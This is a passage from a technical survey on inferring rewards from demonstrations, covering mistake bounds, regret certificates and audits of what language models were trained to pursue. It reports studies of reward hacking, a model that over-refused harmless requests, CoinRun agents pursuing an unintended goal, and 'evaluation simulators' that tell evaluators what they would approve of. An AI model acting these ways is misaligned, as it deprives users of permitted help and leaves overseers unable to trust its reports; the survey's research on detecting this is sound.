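To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner goes through its m demonstrations once and stores the voting rule it was using at each step. It then answers each new question with one of the m stored rules, chosen at random. Each rule was tested on a question that had not been used to form it, and the rules made at most 10 mistakes in total, so the expected error rate on new questions from the same source is at most 10/m, or 1% with a thousand demonstrations.

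That is an average over possible training sets. Joshi and colleagues' theorem requires about 22,400 demonstrations for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. With a million candidates instead of 1,024, it requires only about 38,400.

An imperfect demonstrator needs gentler treatment, because a single wrong demonstration would remove the true reward for good. Joshi and colleagues therefore replace the doubling and zeroing with factors of 1 + γ and 1 − γ, where γ is a step size between 0 and 1. For an always-correct or always-wrong scoring of answers, they prove that

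learner's mistakes ≤ (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's mistakes + log₂|R| / γ.

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and the demonstrator gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong. The best step size is about 0.07, and the learner makes at most 283 more mistakes than the demonstrator, or 2.8% of the questions. With a million questions and the same error rate, the excess is at most about 2,830 mistakes, or 0.28%, so a hundred times as much data makes the guarantee ten times as tight. With a perfect demonstrator, the limit stays at 10 mistakes, so the same increase in data makes the guarantee a hundred times as tight.

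With tolerance ε, the number of demonstrations the learner needs scales as 1/ε for a perfect demonstrator and, in the worst case, as 1/ε² for an imperfect one. Setting γ also requires a rough idea of how good the demonstrator is.

### Returning two answers

In September 2026, Chakraborty and Ma proved that a learner that gives one answer cannot avoid the 1/ε² factor, and that the factor disappears if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts.

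Their example has one question and two answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% of the time when ε = 0.01. A learner that picks at random is right 50% of the time, which is not within one percentage point of the demonstrator. To do better, it has to work out which answer the demonstrator prefers, and it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure. If the preference is half as strong, it needs four times as many. A learner that returns both a and b is always right and needs no demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma describe this as a change from estimating a small bias to covering the possibilities.

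Their general method also keeps a weight for each candidate. The learner's first answer has the highest total weight. Its second answer has the highest total weight among the candidates that reject the first. For right-or-wrong rewards, the learner then multiplies a candidate's weight by 1.5 if the candidate accepts the demonstrator's answer but neither of the learner's, and by 0.75 if it accepts one of the learner's answers but not the demonstrator's. No weight reaches zero, so bad demonstrations cannot eliminate the true reward.

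The total weight again never increases. The learner picks its answers so that the candidates only it satisfies have at least twice the weight of those only the demonstrator satisfies. The first group then loses a quarter of its weight and the second gains half, so the loss is at least as large as the gain. If the learner fails b questions that the demonstrator gets right, and gets right a questions that the demonstrator fails, the true reward's weight is 1.5^b × 0.75^a, which is at least 1.5^(b − a). This weight can't exceed the initial total, so with 1,024 candidates b − a is at most 17, however many questions there are and however poor the demonstrator is.

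The table leaves out constant factors and the extra demonstrations needed for a higher level of confidence. N is the number of candidate rewards.

| Demonstrator | Answers the learner gives | Demonstrations needed | Increase for a tolerance ten times as tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | One | log N / ε | 10 times |
| Any | One | log N / ε² | 100 times |
| Any | k, at least two | log N / (ε log k) | 10 times |

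Joshi and colleagues had found the saving from a larger k for perfect demonstrators. Chakraborty and Ma extend it to all demonstrators, but only for a reward fixed before training. If one policy must match the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once, the 1/ε rate still holds, but the saving from a larger k disappears when the tolerance is much smaller than 1/k.

The comparison favours the learner, which gets several attempts to the demonstrator's one. It suits tasks where answers are easy to check, for example by running a program against tests. A robot that has to act once gets no benefit unless someone chooses between its two plans. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much is lost when the checker makes mistakes.

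### Competing under every candidate reward

Hedging against an unknown reward is an older idea than language models. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) applied it to tasks with many steps. It improved on the method of Abbeel and Ng, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and finds a policy whose feature totals match the expert's. Matching guarantees that the learner performs about as well as the expert, whatever the weights are, but it also prevents the learner from doing much better than a poor expert.

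Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. The learner maximises

min over w of [w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)],

where μ lists the average discounted total of each feature and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1.

The learner can always achieve a payoff of at least zero. If the opponent had to choose the reward first, the learner could respond with the best policy for that reward, which is at least as good as the expert's. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of choice makes no difference in a game like this, so the learner can do just as well when it goes first.

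The learner can sometimes do better than the expert. Suppose a driver scores 5 for speed and 5 for distance from other cars, and more of each is better. One available policy scores 8 and 4, and another scores 4 and 8. If the learner picks between them with equal probability at the start of each trip, it averages 6 on both features. That is 1 more than the driver on each, so it earns a higher average reward however the two are weighted. The learner has to know that both features are good, but not how the driver trades them off. The guarantee only holds on average, though, and on every trip the learner does worse than the driver on one of the two features.

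The algorithm finds such a mixture by updating weights on the features. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. Finally, it mixes the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds and the number of recordings both grow with the logarithm of the number of features. With no expert, the same algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case reward.

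Joshi and colleagues note that one can adapt this work to questions and answers by treating each candidate reward as a feature. The adapted version needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² even when the demonstrator is perfect.

A large neural network can represent so many rewards that no policy does well under all of them. Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keep only the rewards under which the expert comes close to the best possible score. Their method, PAGAR, applies minimax regret training to this set, with the adversary choosing rewards instead of levels. The policy being trained is called the protagonist. A second policy, the antagonist, learns to score as high as possible under the current reward, and the gap between their scores estimates the protagonist's regret. A search then changes the reward to widen the gap, with a penalty if the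 expert starts to score poorly under it.

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable under certain conditions. The set must include rewards that score every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, and these must rank policies reliably near the top of their range. Some policy must also stay close to the expert's performance under all the rewards in the set, including the misleading ones. The trainer must choose how close the expert has to come to the best score. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on the results, but judging the results requires knowing more about the goal than the demonstrations reveal.

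The researchers tested PAGAR on maze tasks in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. With either ten demonstrations or one, it learned good policies from less experience than the adversarial imitation methods it builds on. With ten demonstrations from one maze, it also did better than those methods in three mazes with different layouts. On four simulated walking and running tasks with stored data, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score on three, in one case from 80.8 to 92.9, and made no difference on the fourth. These results support the approach, though in every task the researchers could check success against a known reward.

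### Where the guarantees stop

Joshi and colleagues' guarantee requires the true reward to be in the class. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example of what can happen when it isn't. The answers are the numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner considers two candidate rewards, "only 1 is correct" and "only 2 is correct". Every round actually has two correct answers. One is either 1 or 2 and stays the same in every round, and the other is a random number from 3 to 100. The demonstrator shows only the random one. This doesn't tell the learner whether 1 or 2 is correct, so it can expect to be wrong about half the time, although one of these answers would have been right in every round.

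Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different setting in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*. Their candidates are rules that each give one answer per question, and the correct answers are the ones given by an unknown group of these rules. A single demonstration cannot eliminate any one rule. For example, if the rules are "always 0" and "always 1" and the demonstrator answers 0, then 1 may also be correct. The learner can still make progress by tracking which groups remain possible. But Shao and colleagues prove that if the correct answers do not come from any such group, the learner can keep making mistakes at a constant rate, even with only two rules.

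More feedback reduces the learner's mistakes here. Pour and colleagues compare the learner with the candidate that most often gets the whole set of correct answers right. If the learner sees only one correct answer per round, its excess mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with three candidates. If it is also told whether its own answer was correct, the excess grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If it sees every correct answer, the excess stays constant for those three candidates. Pour and colleagues also object to how Joshi and colleagues score a learner when no candidate is right, because that standard favours the candidate that accepts the most demonstrations, which may also accept many wrong answers.

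Making the class very large is an obvious precaution, since the bound grows only with the logarithm of its size, but the bound is still large for neural networks. At 32 bits per weight, the bound for a reward model with a million weights is 32 million mistakes. Guaranteeing an average error of 1% would then take 3.2 billion demonstrations. The algorithm as written also stores a weight for every candidate, which is infeasible for a class this large. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions may be practical, but leave open whether they would improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Pour and colleagues replace the size of the class with a measure that can be finite for infinite classes, but this does not make the computation any easier.

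The guarantee for new questions also requires them to come from the same source as the training questions. Suppose one training question in a thousand is about drug doses. A policy that gets all of these wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1%, but if a hospital uses it only for drug doses, it is always wrong. As with rewards reused in changed environments, good performance in one setting does not limit the damage in another. The limit of 10 mistakes, however, holds for any sequence of questions, as long as a demonstrator supplies a correct answer after each one. A hospital with such a demonstrator would get at most 10 wrong answers in total, though it would not be told when they happened.

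The benchmark throughout is the demonstrator's performance. If the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, a learner that is right 59% of the time meets the benchmark with ε = 0.01. Syed and Schapire's learner can exceed it, but only when someone specifies which features are good.

Finally, as with generation in Gold's framework, producing good answers does not enable the learner to judge other people's. In the example with sets of 11 and 10 answers, the weighted vote always gives the one answer that the two sets share, which is correct, and the two candidates keep equal weights forever. If another system proposes one of the 19 remaining answers, the learner cannot tell whether it is among the ten correct answers or the nine wrong ones.

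## What observed behaviour can certify about operators' values

Suppose a hospital robot has learned from a nurse's demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed. Before the hospital uses it, someone should be able to say how badly it might do by the nurse's standards, and how sure they are. A *certificate* is a statement that holds with a stated confidence under listed assumptions. One example is Joshi and colleagues' limit of 10 mistakes, which holds for any sequence of questions if the true reward is among the 1,024 candidates and the demonstrator is always right.

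That limit compares the learner with the demonstrator, whereas regret compares it with the best possible policy. Nobody can calculate the robot's regret directly because the nurse's reward isn't written down.

### Bounding regret under an unknown reward

The hospital robot comes from Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who developed a way to bound its regret from demonstrations alone. They assume that the learner knows the environment, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known reliability. They also treat all weightings as equally plausible at the start. The method has four steps:

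1. Draw a large sample of reward functions, so that those which explain the demonstrations better turn up more often.
2. For each sampled reward, work out the best policy and its total reward.
3. Subtract the total that the robot's policy would earn under the same reward. The difference is the robot's regret if that reward is the true one.
4. Sort the regrets and report a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of them do not exceed.

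The sizes of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise rescaling the reward could make the regret arbitrarily large.

A finite sample gives only an estimate of the quantile, so Brown and Niekum go slightly further up the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, they would report the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that the reported figure is not too low. The certificate therefore contains two percentages. One is the share of probability over the possible rewards that the bound covers, and the other is the confidence that sampling error has not made the bound too low. More computing time reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about the nurse's reward.

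Here is a small example with three rewards.

| Reward | Probability after the demonstrations | Robot's regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.90 |

A and B together have a probability of 0.96, so the 95% bound is 0.10, while a 97% bound would be 0.90. The 95% bound would still be 0.10 if the regret under C were 900. Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, *conditional value at risk*, which averages the regret over the worst cases and so reflects the regret under C. The worst 5% is four percentage points from C and one from B, so the average is (4 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.10)/5 = 0.74.

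Neither figure accounts for a reward that the designer left out. Suppose the nurse also cares about the patient's dignity, and no feature describes it. The nurse's real reward then has zero probability however many demonstrations the robot sees, because demonstrations only move probability between A, B and C. The robot's regret under that reward could be any size, whichever quantile the designer reports.

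### How tight the bound was in simulation

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain. The 95% bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The true regret was below the bound in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, calculated for the same policies, came to about 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. Regret on these grids cannot exceed 10, so neither figure ruled out any possible regret. The older bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

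The older bound is looser partly because it holds for every weighting of the features, including weightings that the demonstrations make very unlikely. The newer bound relies on its starting probabilities, and the test favoured it because the researchers drew each true reward at random from the same range of weightings that the method assumed. That condition doesn't hold for a real operator such as a nurse, whose values are not drawn at random from a range that an engineer chose.

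The bound also depends on how reliable the learner assumes the demonstrator is. When the simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time but the researchers set the reliability as if it were nearly perfect, the bound was often below the true regret. Lower settings worked well. Brown and Niekum left the problem of choosing the setting for a particular person to later work.

An experiment in a driving simulator used the bound to rank three policies from a single 100-step recording, in which the car changed lanes at random and never hit anything.

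| Policy | Collisions | Bound for the worst possible weighting | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound puts all the weight on the feature where a policy differs most from the demonstration. The safe driving policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, so this bound ranks it worst. The 95% bound ranks the policies correctly because it also accounts for the actions the demonstrator passed over. Someone who cared only about one lane would not have kept leaving it, as the demonstrator did.

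### Has the robot seen enough demonstrations?

A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking for help. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of demonstrations as sufficient when

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α,

where the user chooses the tolerance ε and the confidence α. To make ε meaningful to someone who has never seen the reward's units, they rescale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and a policy that acts at random has a regret of 1.

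They compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first stops once the learned policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row, which can happen merely because the person keeps demonstrating the same thing. The second holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces them. This leaves less data for learning and requires an exact match even where several actions are equally good.

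The researchers ran all three rules in four simulated tasks. In the two with a finite number of states, the regret rule was almost always right about when to stop, and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-back test. It was also more accurate than that test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Waiting for an unchanged policy took slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but led to many more wrong decisions. Under the older theoretical bounds, a robot would have needed between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations to certify a regret of 0.1. Letting the robot request demonstrations in the states where its bound was highest reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a further 13%.

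Eleven people taught simulated robots to cross a grid and to drive. With a tolerance of 0.3, the regret rule stopped after they had demonstrated an action in 22% of the grid's states and 25% of the driving states, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. It did so even though 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones contained mistakes. Participants also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

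In this study, each participant either received a reward function or designed one for the environment, so the robot's features could describe the goal. Trinh and colleagues list shared features among their assumptions. If the hospital robot's features leave out the patient's dignity, the robot may still report that it has seen enough demonstrations.

### Certificates for a different environment

The calculation in steps 2 and 3 works for any environment whose rules the learner knows, even one where nobody has demonstrated anything. The bound it produces there may come almost entirely from the starting probabilities. In the three-room house, the starting probabilities make no difference, because every kitchen value between −9 and 1 fits the recordings and gives the robot a regret of 0.

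Now someone locks the study door, and the robot stays in the hall. If the kitchen's value k is positive, the robot should have gone there, and its regret is 10k. Otherwise its regret is 0. A learner that started with every value of k from −9 to 1 equally likely calculates a 95% bound on regret of 5. One that started with values from −1 to 1 equally likely calculates 9, and one that assumed k could not be positive calculates 0. All three learners have the same recordings and calculate correctly, so a reader of the certificate needs to see the starting probabilities as well as the bound.

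### Auditing what a language model was trained to do

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, inferring from a model's behaviour which objective it acts on. They usually compare its answers before and after a stage of training and look for a reward that would explain the change. The data are pairs of answers, with the later one treated as better.

In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to complete sentences with polite adjectives and then tried to recover the reward. With only the non-toxic example from each pair, the recovered reward classified sentences with a precision of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing on their balanced data. Adding the toxic examples raised precision to about 0.74.

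Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, turned the idea into a three-stage audit. They first trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so that they had a known reward to check the audit against.

In the first stage, the auditor collects an answer to each prompt from both the original model and the trained model, then infers a probability distribution over reward functions, each a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model. In the second stage, the auditor adds data in five rounds and checks that the distribution narrows and that the reward becomes less certain on unusual inputs. In the third stage, the auditor trains the original model on the average recovered reward and compares the result with the model trained on the classifier.

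The recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and in 77% for one with 8 billion. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both sizes. They also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts. The spread of the recovered rewards, which measures uncertainty, separated the affected answers from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's output scored below 0.6, so the uncertainty contained information that the answers' toxicity did not.

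The third stage produced the most persuasive result. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as the model trained on the classifier.

### A narrower distribution can hide the ambiguity

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the distribution over weights. Its logarithm was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five sequential rounds, while accuracy barely changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They interpret the fall in volume as a reduction in non-identifiability, but volume can shrink while the ambiguity that matters remains.

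Suppose insults and swear words always appear together in the data. The learner can then estimate only the sum of their weights from the pairs. If it starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and measures the sum to within 0.1, the volume of plausible weights shrinks a great deal, and more pairs would shrink it further. But the difference between the two weights is as uncertain as it was at the start, so the learner still can't tell whether the model avoids insults or swear words.

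The approximation that Bou and colleagues use makes this harder to notice because it treats the weights as independent. In this example, each weight's actual standard deviation after the update is 0.71, but the approximation would give 0.10. An auditor would do better to look for directions in which the distribution has not narrowed, and to collect pairs that separate the features involved.

### Learning from misranked pairs

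*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, focuses on the hardest pairs, which the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It calls these pairs, rather than failed attempts at a task, "failures". The method adds a correction to the reward, trains it only on these pairs, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a larger margin.

The experiments used 20,000 pairs for each of several models with 135 to 410 million parameters. After a model was trained on the recovered reward, about 6% of its answers to test prompts were toxic, compared with 9% using standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% using the toxicity classifier itself.

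Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter margin shrinks the set of consistent rewards, and conclude that it reduces ambiguity. But the only rankings this excludes are those with a tie on one of the hard pairs. Any reward that ranks all the pairs correctly will meet the stricter margin if it is multiplied by a large enough number, and its ranking of every possible answer stays the same. In practice, the method does influence which reward the training settles on, and the toxicity figures suggest that this is useful.

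Their results on a 410-million-parameter model also distinguish between classifying answers correctly and matching the classifier's reward, which are easy to confuse. The table shows one family of methods. The F1 score measures how well the reward classifies answers as toxic or not, with 1 as the best. The distance from the classifier's reward is 0 if the two sets of scores match after shifting and rescaling.

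| How the method picks hard pairs | F1 score | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| It treats all pairs alike | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| By its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| By the true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The best classifier was the furthest from the known reward. (The paper's text gives it the smallest distance, but the table contradicts this.) The version closest to the known reward used the true labels to find its mistakes, and someone auditing a real model would not have those labels.

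### Picking out the trained model's answer

*IR³*, a method from February 2026, trains a reward network on sets of five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original. The network learns to score the trained model's answer highest. With enough data, the difference between two answers' scores shows how much more the training favoured one than the other. The scores for each prompt still include an unknown constant, as EnergyFlow's scores do for each state.

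The researchers tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five known reward models in turn, using 50,000 comparisons for each. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones. The researchers then trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the fresh models to the originals in 46% to 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

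To look for reward hacking, they split the recovered score into contributions from many features and checked which contributions were unusually large on known examples of hacking. In a model that wrote too much, for instance, these features included restating points and adding needless caveats. The suspect features' total contribution separated hacked answers from others with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules and for the training reward. Penalising the features in a model that was too cautious cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused harmful ones.

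This step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. As in Gold's framework, the labelled failures provide information that the successes don't. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the method when hacking takes a form nobody anticipated.

### Agreement with a known reward

In all these experiments the researchers knew the reward used in training, and the recovered reward resembled it. This is good evidence that the methods extract real information about the reward, but for two reasons it does not show that they identify it.

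The first is that the researchers measure agreement on answers like those in the data. Suppose the training reward penalises insults, the recovered one penalises swear words, and the two agree on 990 of 1,000 test answers. That agreement would be higher than every figure above, but a model trained on the recovered reward could still insult people in polite language. The reward model for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had the same kind of flaw. Retraining a model on the recovered reward is a harder test, because the new model may produce answers that the pairs did not include. But the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps its answers close to familiar ones. *IR³* explicitly seeks only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

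The second reason is that a model may not pursue the reward it was trained on, as the CoinRun agents showed. If audits were scored against the training reward, an auditor who correctly inferred "reach the end" from the agents' behaviour would score badly, and one who wrongly inferred "get the coin" would score perfectly. To check an audit against what the model pursues, the auditor has to test the model in situations where the candidate objectives would lead to different behaviour.

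### Honest answers and approved answers

It is particularly hard to tell from a model's answers whether its objective is to report what it believes or to give whatever answer its evaluator would mark as correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues study when training can rule out the second objective in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They call an agent *honest* if it always gives the answer it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable.

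Their example is an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer marking its verdicts. If the engineer is right about all the code used in training, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator give the same verdicts and earn full marks. Later, the agent examines code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. The honest agent reports the faults it finds, while the simulator calls the code correct, as the engineer would.

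The theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and the training procedure does not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Under these conditions, the procedure may produce the evaluation simulator, because both agents are optimal throughout training. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then for almost all the environments considered, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because honesty would lower its score.

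The agent gets the engineer's marks on wrong answers as well as right ones, so this limit holds even with much richer data than successes alone. It also applies to what an auditor can certify. Suppose an auditor starts by giving each kind of agent a 50% probability. Both kinds would give the same verdicts on 1,000 pieces of code where the engineer is right, so the probability would still be 50% after those verdicts, and after a million more like them.

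A more general lemma behind the theorem covers any two goals that make the same policies optimal throughout training. "Bring about what the operator values" and "bring about what the operator approves of" meet this condition if the operator judges every training case correctly. The two goals differ when the operator can't see what happened, as with Soares's friend who is supposed to be in hiding. Watching the system earn approval cannot certify which goal it pursues.

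The theorem does not establish how often training produces an evaluation simulator. A training procedure might favour honest agents for reasons unrelated to their scores, and then the third condition would fail. Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence about a model's internal workings as feedback, which would give training a basis for preferring one agent to the other. They do not offer a solution, and they assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, an assumption that may not hold for very advanced systems.

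### Four claims and what each one needs

A trainer who has watched people act may want to make any of four claims, ranging from "the policy does well here" to "the person values this". People often present evidence for an easier claim as evidence for a harder one. For example, a low regret bound supports the first claim even when the rewards behind it differ everywhere outside the training environment.

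Unlike the others, the last claim requires an assumption about which actions or statements reflect what the person really wants. No quantity of recordings can replace that assumption, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The trainer can defend the assumption but has to state it on the certificate.

| Claim | Data it needs | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
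| The policy does well here | Demonstrations from the same source as the cases in which the system will work | The true reward is in the reward class. To match the demonstrator, the trainer needs to accept the demonstrator's level as good enough. To bound regret, the trainer needs the right features, defensible starting probabilities and a good model of the demonstrator's errors. |
| The policy does well elsewhere | Behaviour from environments varied enough that the remaining rewards agree on what to do in the new one, or the operator's answers about cases where they disagree | All of the above, and also that the operator's reward is the same in both places and the learner knows the new environment's rules |
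| The reward is this one | Behaviour under sufficiently different discount factors or environments, or comparisons between short fragments of behaviour | A correct reward class, a correct model of the planner, and a convention for whatever scale and constants the data leave open |
| The person values this | All of the above, with evidence about the person's mistakes and beliefs, such as tasks with known goals or statements made on reflection | A normative assumption about which behaviour and statements reflect the person's values, and grounds for separating what the person values from what the person approves of when misinformed |
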